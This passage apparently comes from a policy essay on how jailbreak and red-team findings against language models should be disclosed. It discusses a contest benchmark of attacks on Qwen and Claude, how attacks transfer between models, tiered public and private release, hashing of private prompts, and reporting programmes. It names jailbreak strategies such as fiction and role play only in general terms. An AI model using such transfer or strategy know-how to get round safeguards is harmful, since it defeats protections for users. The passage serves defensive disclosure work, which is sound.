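Anyone can use the public software to test their own attacks under the contest's conditions. The public attacks, which are 95 of the benchmark's 276 attacks on Qwen, are much less useful for predicting what a strong model will resist, because the organisers chose them for their failure to transfer. A developer who tested a new model only on these attacks could easily get a reassuring result.

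They may also be less harmless than the selection implies, because the transfer test ran each attack only once per model. An attack that worked 5 percent of the time on each of ten closed models, independently, would still have a 60 percent chance of failing on all ten. Running each attack several times per model would make a safer filter for a public release.

The company tier has a different gap, because these rules send the attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 to Anthropic and the two government institutes but not to OpenAI or Google. Those attacks transferred best to other models, so they were among the most useful for other companies to study. A rival can request an evaluation to learn how often attacks succeed against its model overall, but it can't examine the prompts that caused the failures. Sharing each attack with the developer of every model it works on would close this gap, and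 the replay data already show which models those are.

Timm and colleagues used a simpler division. They published overall results without the operational details and sent companies the full version before release. Government bodies, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can apply for the full version.

A strategy-indexed record can be split into public and private parts in a similar way. The domain, model and safeguard versions, budget, judge, counts, retests and predictions can usually be public, because readers need them to check the claim and attackers gain little from them. Exact prompts, strings and detailed conditions of use should go to the affected developers and to institutes that can rerun the test. The tester can also publish a hash of the private file so later readers can confirm that nobody changed the prompts between tests.

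If strategies stay predictive longer than prompts, publishing a new strategy could also help attackers for longer. Naming a familiar approach, such as fiction or role play, does little harm. But filters catch far fewer attacks of kinds they were not trained on, so developers should receive an unreported strategy first, with examples they can use to train a defence. The public record can use a general label for the strategy until developers have had time to respond.

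How long that should take depends on the possible harm, but there was no agreed scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks when Anthropic published a draft of one in 2026, as the company noted. Anthropic's disclosure rules also differ by subject. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is closed, while anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement and may publish once the timing is coordinated. The article attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk.

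The think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally, assess their severity and hold monthly meetings with model providers. A central collection would help testers notice when one strategy works on several companies' models. It would also be an attractive target for theft, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not storing reports and letting the reporter choose who receives them. A central body could reduce the risk by storing only the strategies and results and leaving the working prompts with each developer.

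Some evidence shouldn't be in any tier. Possessing or submitting sexual images of children can be a crime, even when done to document a fault. FLARE-AI therefore asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. In other dangerous domains, a tester can usually record the verdict and the judge's reasons without the harmful answer.
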